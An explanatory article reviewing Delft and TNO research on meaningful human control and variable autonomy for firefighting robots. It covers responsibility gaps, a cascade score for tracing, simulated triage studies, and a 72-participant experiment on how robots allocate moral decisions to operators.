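# Mark Neerincx and colleagues on meaningful human control and variable autonomy in firefighting robot teams

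## Why firefighting robots raise a question of human control

Fire services send robots into burning buildings that are too dangerous for people. A firefighter usually drives the robot by remote control from a safe distance, watching its camera images. Researchers are trying to make these robots more independent, which raises the question of who decides what a robot does when its actions can affect someone's life, and who is responsible for the outcome.

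Ruben Verhagen, Mark Neerincx and Myrthe Tielman of Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) study that question. Verhagen worked on it for a doctorate that Neerincx and Tielman supervised. Neerincx, who also works at the Dutch research organisation TNO, had earlier co-written papers on how to divide moral decisions between people and machines.

### The robots and the decisions around them

The Rotterdam fire service already uses robots to explore buildings and put out fires. According to Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, such robots carry thermal, colour and pinhole cameras, a laser scanner, sensors for temperature and explosion danger, a fire hose and a protective water shield. Firefighters use the data to find the source of the fire, choose between extinguishing and evacuating, and judge whether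 a crew can go in.

The Limburg-Noord brigade first deployed its own robot on 13 May 2025, at a large fire in a 1,000-square-metre shop. Verhagen (2026) recounts in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* that the robot fought the fire from outside before entering areas where hazardous substances kept firefighters out. At an earlier fire in the village of Rutten, two robots, Brutus and Fikthor, went in with cameras so that crews could see where to aim the water, according to Security Management's *Drones en robots van Team Digitale Verkenning afgelopen jaar 330 in actie*. Security Management's *Steeds vaker inzet van drones en robots tijdens incidenten* reports that the Dutch fire-service teams that operate drones and robots had 375 call-outs in 2024, drones and robots combined.

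When firefighters drive a robot by remote control, smoke blocks the cameras they rely on, and driving adds to their already heavy workload. Verhagen reports that Limburg-Noord therefore wants to move beyond remote control. Ideally, the robot would do more of the work by itself, as a teammate would, while firefighters kept the decisions they should not give away.

Verhagen and colleagues call a situation morally sensitive if something a person does or might do can affect, directly or indirectly, someone else's welfare, rights or values. Their example is a decision to keep firefighters safe when that means leaving a victim behind. Choosing which victims to rescue is another, and Verhagen advises against leaving that choice to the robot. Taken literally, the definition covers nearly everything that happens in a burning building, since even a slow route to the next room can delay a victim's rescue.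 To build a usable system, designers therefore have to treat moral sensitivity as a matter of degree and set a threshold.

### Where meaningful human control came from

The Delft team applies the concept of meaningful human control to this problem. It requires that people remain in control of an autonomous system in a way that keeps them morally responsible for what it does. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, traces the concept to the political debate on autonomous weapons and to a 2013 publication by the campaign group Article 36. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), the concern at the time was that such weapons could operate over a wide area for long periods with no human supervisor available. The debate continues, and in 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red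 Cross urged states to negotiate a binding agreement on human control over the use of force (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025, *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*).

For some years, meaningful human control was widely supported but poorly defined. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven observed that policymakers and designers lacked a detailed theory of it, and they proposed two conditions for such control.

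*Tracing* requires that the system's behaviour lead back to at least one designer or user who understands the system and their own moral responsibility for it. *Tracking* requires that the system respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. A robot whose program gives no weight to victims fails the tracking condition if it keeps hosing a storeroom while a victim lies in the next room. A robot that behaves well still fails the tracing condition if neither its operator (the person who supervises it and can overrule it) nor any designer understands both how it makes its choices and that they would be morally responsible for a death. Neither condition requires a person to steer the robot directly, which is why the concept appeals to people who build autonomous machines.

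Whether both conditions are needed to settle responsibility is disputed. Verhagen and colleagues summarise an argument by the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp that tracing alone should do so. He argues that the relevant moral reasons are facts, such as the presence of a victim, which are the same for everyone. A robot that responds to these facts is therefore not responding to one particular person's reasons, so its good behaviour cannot show who is responsible. If Veluwenkamp is right, a test of human control could concentrate on tracing, as the Delft team's later scoring method largely does.

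If the conditions are not met, there can be a responsibility gap, where the machine causes harm and no person can properly answer for it. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four such gaps in 2021. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision to the people it hurt, no official who can account for it in public, or nobody who felt a duty beforehand to prevent the harm.

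Naming a responsible person on paper does not close these gaps. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), a chapter Neerincx co-wrote, gives the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands a difficult traffic situation to its driver, who has neither the time nor the awareness to act and is blamed for a design fault. The chapter treats control as meaningful only if the person has enough time, information and understanding of the situation to use it.

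Their rule for military teams is that only humans make moral decisions, although a machine may carry out a decision that a human has already made, as a guided torpedo does when it hits its target. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship is a harder case, because the human described the target less precisely. They concede that no clear boundary exists and that experts have to judge how much freedom the machine really has.

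The firefighting work applies this military concept in a civilian setting, but the military research had already used a similar scenario. Van Diggelen and colleagues tried out their approach on a search and rescue mission with unarmed, dog-shaped robots after an explosion in a block of flats. Eight soldiers walked through the scenario in virtual reality. Several considered meaningful human control important but did not want it to increase their workload, for instance by requiring them to approve many of the robot's actions. This was an early design exercise with only eight participants, so it is weak evidence, but firefighters have the same complaint about remote control.

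### Letting the level of autonomy vary

*Meaningful Human Command* proposes resolving the conflict between control and autonomy by replacing the concept of "control" with "command", on the model of an officer who gives subordinate commanders room to act. Verhagen and colleagues keep the term "control" but vary the robot's level of independence during the operation, an approach known as variable autonomy.

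Variable autonomy designs differ in what is adjusted, by whom, how, why and when. The firefighting design adjusts who makes a decision. Either the robot or the operator can start the adjustment, which engineers call mixed initiative. There are only two settings, autonomous decision-making by the robot and manual decision-making by the human. The adjustment is preventive, meant to put a human in charge before a moral decision has to be made, and it happens during the mission as the moral sensitivity of the situation changes.

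The human's role is commonly described in relation to the "loop" of the robot's decisions. With a human *in* the loop, the robot needs informed approval for everything it does, as under full remote control. A human *on* the loop supervises and steps in when necessary, for example to overrule the robot's route. With the human *off* the loop, the robot explores the building and makes every decision alone, including moral ones. The Delft design puts the operator on the loop.

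### Dynamic task allocation, from 2020 to 2024

The design builds on *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2020), by van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, including Neerincx. They divided moral decision-making into the tasks of noticing that a situation is morally sensitive, explaining it, and deciding. In dynamic task allocation, a team can distribute these tasks during the work, depending on the time and information available. The paper described the options as team design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of how people and machines work together, each with its requirements, advantages and disadvantages. It gave four examples and applied them to surgical robots and surveillance drones.

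| Pattern (2020) | Who notices a moral decision | Who makes it | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human moral decision maker | The human, who also supervises the ordinary work | The human | Too much or too little work makes the human miss decisions |
| Supported moral decision-making | The human, who no longer supervises the ordinary work | The human, helped by the machine's explanations | Explanations may bias the human |
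| Coactive moral decision-making | The machine, while the human stands by | Human and machine together | The handover may take too long |
| Autonomous moral decision-making | The machine | The machine, using values that people supplied earlier | Impossible with the technology of 2020 |

The 2024 version slightly adapts a pattern that van der Waa and others published in 2021, and it mixes elements of these four. The robot detects moral decisions, as in the coactive pattern, using values that people supplied beforehand, as in the autonomous pattern. However, the operator never goes on standby.

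Before any fire, researchers ask people how morally sensitive they find various firefighting situations and work out which features affect the answers, such as the number of victims, how long the fire has burned and the risk of collapse. They build the result into the robot so that it can predict moral sensitivity. During the mission, the robot explores and extinguishes fires on its own, and it classifies the situation at each decision. It makes the decision itself unless the situation is morally sensitive, in which case it hands the decision to the operator and explains the moral context. The robot also explains how it allocates decisions and why it makes the ones it keeps, so that the operator, who can change the allocation at any time, has grounds for doing so.

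Verhagen and colleagues set three requirements. The robot must identify morally sensitive situations well enough, its explanations must make the supervising operator more aware of what is morally at stake, and those explanations must not push the operator towards a particular choice. The second and third requirements can conflict, because an explanation that stresses the danger to a victim raises awareness but may also influence the operator's decision.

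Neerincx and colleagues expect three advantages. The operator has less work, stays in control of all morally sensitive decisions, and can form an accurate picture of how the robot behaves. They also list three disadvantages. The operator does not make every decision, reading the robot's explanations and allocations takes time, and an operator with too much or too little to do may overlook a moral decision that the robot then makes itself.

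That last disadvantage weakens the promise of human control over all morally sensitive decisions. The promise holds if the robot classifies every situation correctly. If the robot wrongly keeps a moral decision, human control then depends on the operator noticing and taking the decision back. The team later proposed a hit rate to measure how often operators do this.

A deeper difficulty with the rule that machines make no moral decisions is that the 2023 military chapter counts delegating a decision to someone else as a possible moral decision. On that definition, a robot that sorts decisions into its own and the operator's already makes some moral decisions. The chapter describes a machine that only recognises moral sensitivity as having "a light form of moral agency". The design does give a human the decisions that the robot recognises as moral, and lets the human correct the robot's sorting.

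### Why the robot should not decide alone

Verhagen and colleagues are not convinced that fully autonomous moral agents are feasible or desirable in a team with people, although letting the robot make all decisions would have avoided the sorting problem. The doubt about feasibility goes back to 2020, when van der Waa and colleagues thought such agents unlikely in the short term, if ever. People disagree about moral standards, their values may be impossible to elicit adequately, and it is hard to know when to ask them again. Part of this doubt is a judgement about the technology of the time and could become outdated.

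The argument from responsibility is stronger because it does not depend on how capable the robot is. A robot has no legal position, so a human has to answer for what it does. If the robot makes a wrong moral decision on its own, people may die and there may be a responsibility gap.

The best argument for letting robots decide on their own is that a human decision can come too late. Van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that a surgical robot may have to deal with sudden bleeding in less time than it takes to hand the decision to the surgeon. An operator who is following a fire, a crew and a screen of explanations may be just as slow. The connection can also fail, and the 2023 chapter names indoor settings as places where remote control may break down. A robot that waits for an answer in such a case is still making a moral decision, since waiting also affects the victim. Defenders of autonomy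 can even claim a form of human control. The chapter allows that if all of the robot's values come from people, its decisions are arguably under indirect human control, and this may be the only kind available for very capable machines in complex settings.

The chapter favors making as many moral decisions as possible before the mission, when there is time to think, and leaving only late adjustments to the operator. For instance, a fire commander could decide in advance when the robot should stop extinguishing the fire and search for victims. But the earlier people decide, the less they know about the situation. In a fire, much of what matters, such as where the victims are and whether the floor will hold, may become known only once the robot is inside.

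## How five experts helped turn human control into a score

Designers of autonomous robots increasingly have to guarantee meaningful human control, but they have few ways to check whether they have achieved it. In February 2024, Verhagen and colleagues sought to quantify this control, preferably with some objective measures, because every quantitative measure they found was a subjective rating. A year later, Calvert still saw no general method for assessing it. The workable frameworks came from autonomous weapons and self-driving cars and were too specific to apply easily elsewhere.

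### Earlier attempts to measure control

The broadest earlier attempt came from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who in 2022 described four properties that a team of humans and robots needs. First, designers specify the norms and values that the robot must respect, and build in constraints that keep the team within them. Second, human and robot have compatible models of each other's tasks, abilities and limitations. Third, the people responsible have the ability and authority to change the robot's goals and correct its behaviour. Fourth, the robot's actions are explicitly linked to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Designers can use these as a checklist, but Verhagen and colleagues found that most such properties remain hard to quantify.

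The cascade score covers only tracing, the condition that the robot's behaviour can be traced to a person who understands both that behaviour and their own responsibility for it. The Delft team attributes the score to work on self-driving cars, beginning with *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019). An assessor rates four aspects on a six-point scale: the exercise of operational control, the person's involvement, their ability to understand and interact with the system, and their understanding of their moral responsibility for it. A low rating early in the sequence limits every later result. In one application, the assessors imagined an inattentive driver who struggles to take back control. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) uses a table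 of such ratings to find weaknesses in traceability before they lead to responsibility gaps.

Tracking is the condition that the system responds to the moral reasons that matter. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) proposed a way to order these reasons in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*. For example, a car steers right because the driver intends to leave the motorway. The driver also plans to get home, wants to be rested the next day, and hopes to do well at work. The intention is the most "proximal" of these reasons, usually the simplest and the closest in time to the action, and the others are more "distal". In a fire, the operator's intention to take a decision back is proximal, and the plan to rescue all victims is more distal. The ordering helps designers list the reasons a system should respond to, but does not produce a score.

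### Why the team concentrated on tracing

Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that this approach confuses two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is a mental state that leads someone to act, such as a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, someone who wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to take an umbrella but no normative one.

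The difference matters more in a fire. An operator might believe that a room is empty and want the robot to move on while a victim is lying behind a cabinet. A robot that tracks the operator's intention would leave, while one that tracks the facts would stay. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern the facts, because the theories of responsibility behind the concept treat control as the ability to respond to good reasons, which a drug addict acting on strong desires lacks.

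Veluwenkamp also concludes that tracking cannot single out the responsible person. This conclusion assumes that all normative reasons are the same for everyone, as classical utilitarianism implies, and Verhagen and colleagues present that assumption as fact. A commander who believes she owes special protection to her own crew relies on a reason that outsiders do not share. Anyone who accepts such reasons can still use tracking to assign responsibility.

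Veluwenkamp acknowledges that option. He also considers defining tracking by motivating reasons after all, which would disconnect tracking from the theories of responsibility that made it plausible. He prefers to keep tracking as a requirement on the system's behaviour and use tracing alone to determine who is responsible.

The Delft team suggests that a test could measure only traceability. Veluwenkamp does not go that far, since he still wants the system to respond to the right facts. A high traceability score shows that somebody can answer for the robot, but the robot may still drive past victims.

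### Ninety minutes with five experts

Verhagen and colleagues held one online focus group of about 90 minutes to find out how to measure control in the firefighting design. The five participants were an engineer, a lawyer, a human factors specialist and two computer scientists. All had published on meaningful human control, four of them on how to make it measurable. The researchers gave them six deliberately provocative statements to discuss with one another.

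| Statement | Response |
|---|---|
| Only subjective measures can capture tracing | One expert proposed objective tests of the operator's understanding in specific scenarios |
| The cascade score covers every aspect of tracing | Some thought it missed something; most said that its use depends on the context |
| A minimum final score should define sufficient tracing | All rejected a minimum |
| If the operator overlooks a moral decision because they are unaware of its sensitivity, the robot is not under meaningful human control | Most saw a low level of control; all wanted to know why the operator was unaware |
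| If the operator is aware but overloaded, the robot is still under meaningful human control | All disagreed |
| It matters how many moral decisions the operator takes back, but not how many interventions were necessary | Two experts explicitly agreed |

One person coded the transcript using reflexive thematic analysis, a method that treats the researcher's interpretation as part of the work and does not aim for agreement between coders. The analysis produced six themes. The first is that the cascade score is a valuable tool for quantifying traceability. The second is that meaningful human control is a matter of degree, and the third is that outcomes are indirect evidence of it. The fourth is that any assessment depends on the context and on assumptions that researchers should state. The fifth is that control can come from the design of the system, and that trying to measure it yields requirements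 for that design. The sixth is that control can be made measurable without putting a number on it.

The experts unanimously rejected a pass mark. Because the ratings are subjective, they saw no accurate way to set a minimum and thought designers should aim for the highest score they can get. One expert saw an "intrinsic desire to quantify everything" in the proposal and objected that a threshold automates a decision that the score should only inform. Suryana similarly proposes in a Delft thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, that nobody will ever hear a system described as "fully under meaningful human control". Doing without a pass mark is reasonable for comparing two robots, but a fire service deciding whether to deploy one needs a yes or a no, which the advice to score as high as possible does not provide.

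The experts were more divided on outcomes. Most said that a good or bad result cannot prove whether there was meaningful human control, since a person who is fully in control can make a mistake. Two, however, counted better and ethically sound outcomes among the reasons for wanting such control. One questioned whether outcomes were a correct basis for assessing control, but agreed that they might be indirect evidence when another expert suggested checking them against guidelines. Two experts added that this evidence becomes useful only over many situations.

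Most of the experts thought quantifying control was valuable but very hard to do accurately, and two said a measure of control did not have to be quantitative. The team set out to find a quantitative method and ended up with a hybrid that supplements the numbers with interviews.

A single session with five people is a small basis for a method. Verhagen and colleagues concede that repeating a focus group with other experts until nothing new comes up can be better. But they argue that one group was appropriate for capturing one particular perspective within a specialised field, and say they chose a method of analysis that values rich interpretation over agreement between coders.

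The reply deals with the single coder better than with the choice of participants. People who have published on measuring human control probably think it is worth measuring, and the statements had already centred the discussion on the cascade score. None of the experts knew a better quantitative alternative, but that is weaker support than a comparison of several methods would have been. The group also had no firefighter to judge whether an operator could do what the score requires.

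### Hits, misses and false alarms

The experts discussed outcomes in terms of how the operator responds when the robot keeps a decision for itself. Verhagen and colleagues classify these responses with signal detection theory, a standard way of scoring how well someone picks out the cases that matter. In an invented mission, the robot keeps 20 decisions, 5 of them morally sensitive, and the operator takes back 3 of those 5 and 4 of the other 15.

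| | Operator takes the decision back | Operator leaves it with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Morally sensitive (5) | 3 hits | 2 misses |
| Not morally sensitive (15) | 4 false alarms | 11 correct rejections |

The hit rate is hits divided by hits plus misses, here 3 out of 5, or 60%. The true discovery rate, the team's term for the share of interventions that were needed, is hits divided by hits plus false alarms, here 3 out of 7, or 43%.

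Two experts said that only misses, not false alarms, matter for meaningful human control. An operator who takes back a harmless decision is still paying attention and still responsible, but after a miss, the robot has made a moral decision that no human chose to make. The argument is sound for responsibility, but an operator could reach a hit rate of 100% by taking back all 20 decisions, which amounts to remote control. Only 25% of the interventions would then be necessary, and the operator would lose the saving in workload that justified the robot's autonomy. False alarms therefore matter for judging whether the design works, even if they do not weaken human control.

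Both rates also depend on knowing which decisions were actually sensitive. Researchers can settle that in advance for a simulation, but it is much harder in a real fire, where the robot's prediction may be the only assessment available at the time.

The experts considered it essential to know why an operator missed something, which the hit rate does not measure. All of them saw a miss caused by overload as a sign that meaningful human control was lacking, because the system was demanding more than a person could reasonably do. Most saw a low level of control if the operator was unaware of the moral stakes. One distinguished control in the strict sense, which an operator has as long as they have the authority and capability to intervene, from *meaningful* control, which requires more.

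Another expert asked what happens when the operator had no means of knowing. Responsibility might then pass to the designer, or there might be a responsibility gap. The remedy also depends on the cause. The Delft team suggests that the robot should communicate less if its messages overload the operator, and that operators should get more training if they lack experience. This is why the team wants to interview operators after a simulation.

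### A score in four steps

Verhagen and colleagues then adapted the cascade score to the firefighting design. They kept its four aspects and its arithmetic, and added measures of what operators know and do. Several of these measures use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, in which researchers pause a simulation at random moments, ask the operator what is happening, and score the percentage of correct answers.

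| Step | What the assessor rates | Result of the step | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operational control by the human and by the robot | The higher of the two ratings | The fixed division of work, combined with the control the operator reports |
| 2 | The operator's involvement | The lower of this rating and the result of step 1 | The expected level of supervision, combined with questions about the situation |
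| 3 | The operator's ability to understand the robot and to interact with it | The lowest of these two ratings and the result of step 2 | Questions about the robot's behaviour; hit rate and share of interventions that were needed |
| 4 | The operator's understanding of their moral responsibility | The lower of this rating and the result of step 3 | An interview, combined with the number of outcomes that follow firefighting guidelines |

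One such guideline is not to send in firefighters when the temperature is high enough for substances in the building to ignite by themselves.

The four steps reduce to a single formula:

final score = min( max(*H*, *R*), *I*, *U*, *N*, *M* )

Here *H* and *R* are the operational control of human and robot, *I* is the operator's involvement, *U* their understanding of the robot, *N* their ability to interact with it, and *M* their understanding of their moral responsibility. Because the first step takes the maximum, a robot that does nearly all the work does not lower the score. Each later step takes a minimum, so strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. For example, an operator who understands the robot perfectly but cannot intervene in time gets a low score.

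The paper gives the example of an overloaded operator whose results for the four steps are 3, 3, 0 and 0, and an inexperienced one with 3, 3, 2 and 2. The inexperienced operator has the higher final score, but the overloaded operator has only one problem, the ability to interact, which is rated 0 and reduces the results of steps 3 and 4 to 0. If the other ratings are at least 3, raising that one to 3 lifts the final score from 0 to 3.

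The inexperienced operator falls short in understanding the robot, interacting with it and understanding their moral responsibility. If all three ratings are 2, the final score stays at 2 until all three improve. The team concludes that the overloaded operator's score is easier to improve. That may be true arithmetically, but the number of low ratings is a poor guide to how much work it takes to raise them. One training course might raise all three of the inexperienced operator's ratings, whereas relieving the overloaded operator could require redesigning the robot.

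All five experts agreed that a single final number leaves out information, and the example supports this. They wanted to see the separate scores, which show where a design needs work.

The 2024 proposal does not specify how to convert a percentage of correct answers or an interview into a rating on a six-point scale, or how to combine two measures within one step. It also scores only the operator, whereas the original cascade score can cover designers too. Tracing requires just one person who understands the system and their responsibility, and one of the experts said that human control can be meaningful through either the operator or the designer. A low operator score is therefore a warning about the design, but does not by itself prove that the tracing condition has failed.

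### Human control in simulated triage

Researchers at TNO had taken a different approach to another civilian problem, dividing scarce hospital beds in a pandemic. The first of their two triage experiments built on a 2020 paper on team design patterns that Neerincx co-wrote, though he is not an author of either experiment.

In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), seven health care professionals assigned simulated patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or treatment at home. They assigned 16 patients alone, then 16 more under each of three designs. In the first, a software agent gave advice and the human decided. In the second, called dynamic task allocation, the agent proposed which patients it would handle, and the human could overrule the proposal. In the third, the agent made every decision using values the human had supplied in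 a questionnaire.

The professionals felt most in control when the agent only gave advice, and most of them ranked that design first. Under dynamic task allocation, they valued being able to overrule the agent, but five struggled to keep an overview, partly because the agent could fill beds they needed for their own patients. When the agent decided everything, they felt neither in control nor responsible, even though it was applying their own values. This challenges the idea that people can control a machine by instructing it beforehand.

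They also made little use of the agent's explanations. "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients," one said. Some relied on the agent's judgment more than their own. The study had seven participants, who all tried the designs in the same order, so it cannot establish which design is best. But it raises doubts about the firefighting design, which depends on operators reading the robot's explanations under similar pressure.

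The 2021 paper proposed three measures of human control: how much control people experience, whether the team follows ethical guidelines, and whether its behaviour matches the human's moral values. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) called these subjective, normative and moral control, and tested them on 21 participants with no medical background. Participants first worked alone and then under the same three designs, this time in random order. They had three intensive care beds and six ward beds for 16 patients.

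The designs differed clearly only in normative control. Overall, 54% of decisions followed the guidelines. Dynamic task allocation did best, followed by advice from the agent, while the fully autonomous agent did not differ significantly from people working alone. Participants' ratings of their own control and their satisfaction with the decisions did not differ significantly between the designs. The measure of moral control failed because decisions were unrelated to the values participants had stated about age, gender, marital status and profession. Van den Bosch and colleagues blame their method, since a few direct questions probably did not make people think hard about their values.

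The result is encouraging for dynamic task allocation, though it comes from laypeople in a simplified hospital. It also supports the Delft team's wish for objective measures, because asking participants only how much control they felt would have shown no difference between designs that led to quite different decisions.

Compliance with guidelines is also an imperfect measure. An experienced ambulance nurse had judged in advance which decisions were acceptable for each patient, without considering how many beds were free. Participants sometimes appeared to send a fit but seriously ill patient to the ward to save an intensive care bed for someone sicker, and the measure counted that as a violation. The fourth step of the firefighting score likewise penalizes operators who depart from the guidelines for a good reason.

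## An experiment with 72 people and two simulated robots

The team first tried its 2024 scoring method on people supervising a robot in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025), a study with 72 participants and two simulated firefighting robots. The researchers wanted to know how much a robot should decide on its own, and what it should explain when it keeps a decision or hands one over. They presented the study in June 2025 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

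### Predicting moral sensitivity

To let the robots predict how morally sensitive a decision is, the team asked expert firefighters which features of a fire matter most in four recurring decisions, and got four for each. The team then described versions of these decisions to 54 people, who rated them from 0 (not morally sensitive) to 6 (extremely morally sensitive) and said what changes would have led them to a different rating. This produced 1,153 data points. Since 54 people rating two versions of each of the four decisions could give at most 432 direct ratings, most of the data presumably came from the question about changes.

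Verhagen and colleagues fitted a linear regression to each decision, dropping the duration of the fire because it did not significantly predict the ratings.

| Decision | Main influences on predicted moral sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Keep searching for victims, or switch to fighting the fire | Compared with no victims, several add 4.65 and an unknown number adds 3.74 |
| Extinguish first, or evacuate first | Fast smoke adds 2.22 compared with slow smoke; an unknown fire source adds 1.73 |
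| Send firefighters in to find the fire source | Compared with no victims, one adds 3.76 and several add 3.26 |
| Send a firefighter in to rescue a critically injured victim | Time until collapse, temperature, and distance between victim and fire source |

The formula for the rescue decision is:

*M* = 6.47 − 0.050*R* − 1.91*T* − 0.48*D*

*M* is the predicted moral sensitivity and *R* is the number of minutes until the building may collapse. *T* is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if above. *D* is 1 if the victim is close to the fire source and 0 if far away. The prediction rises by 0.5 for every ten minutes that pass.

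The 54 people also rated how comfortable they would feel if the robot made each decision, from −3 to +3. A further regression showed that comfort turned negative at a moral sensitivity of 4.2. The team treated 4.2 as the appropriate point for handing a decision to a human, and deliberately set the robots' allocation thresholds on either side of it. The less autonomous robot hands over any decision above 3.5, and the more autonomous robot any decision above 5.0. For a distant victim and a high temperature, the rescue formula gives these results:

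| Minutes until collapse | Predicted moral sensitivity | Less autonomous robot (3.5) | More autonomous robot (5.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.47 − 3.00 = 3.47 | Keeps the decision | Keeps the decision |
| 40 | 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47 | Hands it over | Keeps the decision |
| 20 | 6.47 − 1.00 = 5.47 | Hands it over | Hands it over |

The case with 60 minutes left only illustrates the arithmetic, because the temperature in the simulation does not exceed the safety threshold until 50 minutes remain. The case with 40 minutes left matters most for the experiment. The prediction is above 4.2, but the more autonomous robot still makes the decision unless a human takes it back.

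Some of the numbers are odd. A victim close to the fire source lowers the prediction by 0.48, although that victim is presumably in more danger. With 20 minutes left, the result is 4.99, and the more autonomous robot would decide by itself whether to send someone in for a critically injured person. People may have found the choice clearer when the victim was close to the fire, but the regression cannot show why they answered that way. In response to general concerns about their model, Verhagen and colleagues say that it simplifies real fires but is easy to interpret, and that their contribution is the study of autonomy and explanations rather than the model.

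### The simulated fire

Participants saw a two-dimensional map of a building with 14 offices, several fires and several victims. They supervised the robot through buttons and a message window. The building could burn for 150 simulated minutes before collapsing. Each simulated minute took six seconds of real time, so a task lasted at most 15 real minutes.

The two robots, called Brutus and Titus, both searched the nearest unexplored office and followed firefighting guidelines. They differed only in their allocation thresholds. The less autonomous robot gave the human 70.62% of the decisions, and the more autonomous robot gave the human 18.58%. Each participant worked with both robots, and the researchers varied the order and swapped the names between participants. Participants could take over any decision the robot kept, or return any decision it handed to them.

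Decisions had mild consequences. If the robot extinguished a fire before evacuating a victim, iron sometimes fell from the roof and blocked the exit. If it evacuated the victim first, the fire sometimes spread. Firefighters sent into conditions that were too dangerous always turned back, so sending them in at the wrong moment never killed anyone. Most participants rescued every victim, and nobody rescued fewer than 82%. The team had designed the task to be achievable so that differences in success would not distort the trust ratings, but this gave participants little reason to feel that a bad decision was serious.

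### Three kinds of explanation

For each decision, the robot described the situation and the options, gave the predicted moral sensitivity, and explained who would decide. One group of participants got no additional information. A second group also saw a chart, made with a method called SHAP, of how far each feature moved the prediction up or down from an average. A third group also saw the potential good and bad consequences of both options, which the researchers had written beforehand. Each participant got the same kind of explanation from both robots.

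The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. They expected people to trust the less autonomous robot more and to have more control over it. They thought that explaining consequences would make people trust the more autonomous robot less and overrule it more often, and would increase control over both robots. They reasoned that a chart of feature contributions might make the robot look more capable than it is, while consequences would draw attention to the moral stakes.

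Participants rated their trust after each task, on separate scales for capacity (words such as "reliable" and "skilled") and morality (words such as "ethical" and "sincere"). The software recorded how often they left the robot's allocation unchanged, and they reported in a short survey whether they agreed with it. The researchers also interviewed 22 of the 72 participants.

### Do people prefer to be more involved?

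People placed more moral trust in the less autonomous robot, rating it 5.81 out of 7 on average, against 5.44 for the more autonomous one. Trust in the robots' capacity did not differ significantly (5.92 against 5.65). Verhagen and colleagues suggest that trust in their capacity depended more on the robots' consistent behaviour, such as following guidelines and rescuing victims, than on how many decisions they made themselves.

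Participants also agreed more with the less autonomous robot's allocations, both in the survey and in their behaviour. The difference in behaviour was the study's clearest result (p < 0.0001). The team concludes from this and from participants' stated preferences that people prefer more involvement over higher autonomy.

The participants' preferences are weak evidence that people want more involvement. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed any difference between the robots, even though one gave them nearly four times the share of decisions that the other did. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one, and 5 had no preference. So fewer than a third of all participants noticed the difference and preferred more involvement. The paper reports no statistical test of this split. A sign test on the 33 people who had a preference gives p ≈ 0.08, so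 a split this uneven could plausibly be chance.

The behavioural result is better evidence, since people can respond to an allocation without being able to describe the rule behind it, but it also has limits. On the more autonomous robot, participants took back on average only 26.99% of the decisions it had kept at a moral sensitivity of 4.2 or higher. If they wanted to be more involved, they could have pressed a button to take back more. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that participants struggled to act on their responsibility, and recommend that the robot hand over more decisions from the start.

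That recommendation makes sense if operators usually accept the allocation the robot proposes, whether or not they prefer more involvement. A participant who left a decision rated 4.5 with the robot may have thought the robot could handle it, and the team does not report telling participants that 4.2 was the appropriate limit. The team also suspects that people would not want to make nearly all the decisions themselves, so the result supports choosing one robot over the other, but not increasing involvement without limit.

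### Do explanations make people take more responsibility?

None of the explanations significantly affected trust. Two bachelor's theses that Verhagen and Tielman supervised had found similar results in similar simulated fires. Pandeva (2024), in *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent*, added general rules to the robot's messages, such as how often a certain combination of features leads to a handover. This did not significantly affect trust or satisfaction with the explanations. Ibanez (2024), in *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time*, shortened the explanations as participants gained experience, which did not significantly affect trust or supervision. Each experiment had only 40 participants, so either could have missed a modest effect.

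In the 2025 experiment, participants who saw explanations of potential consequences overruled the robots' allocations significantly more often than participants in either of the other groups, mainly by taking decisions back. With the more autonomous robot, they took back a growing share of decisions once moral sensitivity passed 4.1, while the other two groups showed no such rise. The team saw this pattern in a graph but did not test it, and some points represent as few as 12 decisions.

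The kind of explanation had a small overall effect on what participants did with an allocation. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.086. The very low p-value (p < 0.0001) overstates the evidence for this effect, because the test treats all decisions as independent, although decisions by the same person tend to be similar. The reported statistics imply about 1,900 decisions, or some 26 per participant. A separate analysis of each participant's agreement rate avoids this problem and still shows an effect, with p-values below 0.05, so the effect is probably real.

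The result less clearly supports the paper's conclusion that people "take on greater moral responsibility". People may take a decision back because they feel responsible for it, because a list of bad outcomes alarms them, or because they doubt the robot's competence. The 2024 design required that explanations not push the operator towards a particular choice, but the experiment did not test whether the lists of consequences met that requirement.

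The interviews give the claim some support. Participants who had seen consequences gave five reasons for taking decisions back that concerned human control and responsibility. One person said that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". But participants who had seen feature contributions gave four such reasons. Only the group without additional information gave none, and one of its members complained of not understanding how the robot calculated moral sensitivity. The interviews are therefore better evidence that some additional explanation helps than that showing consequences in particular does.

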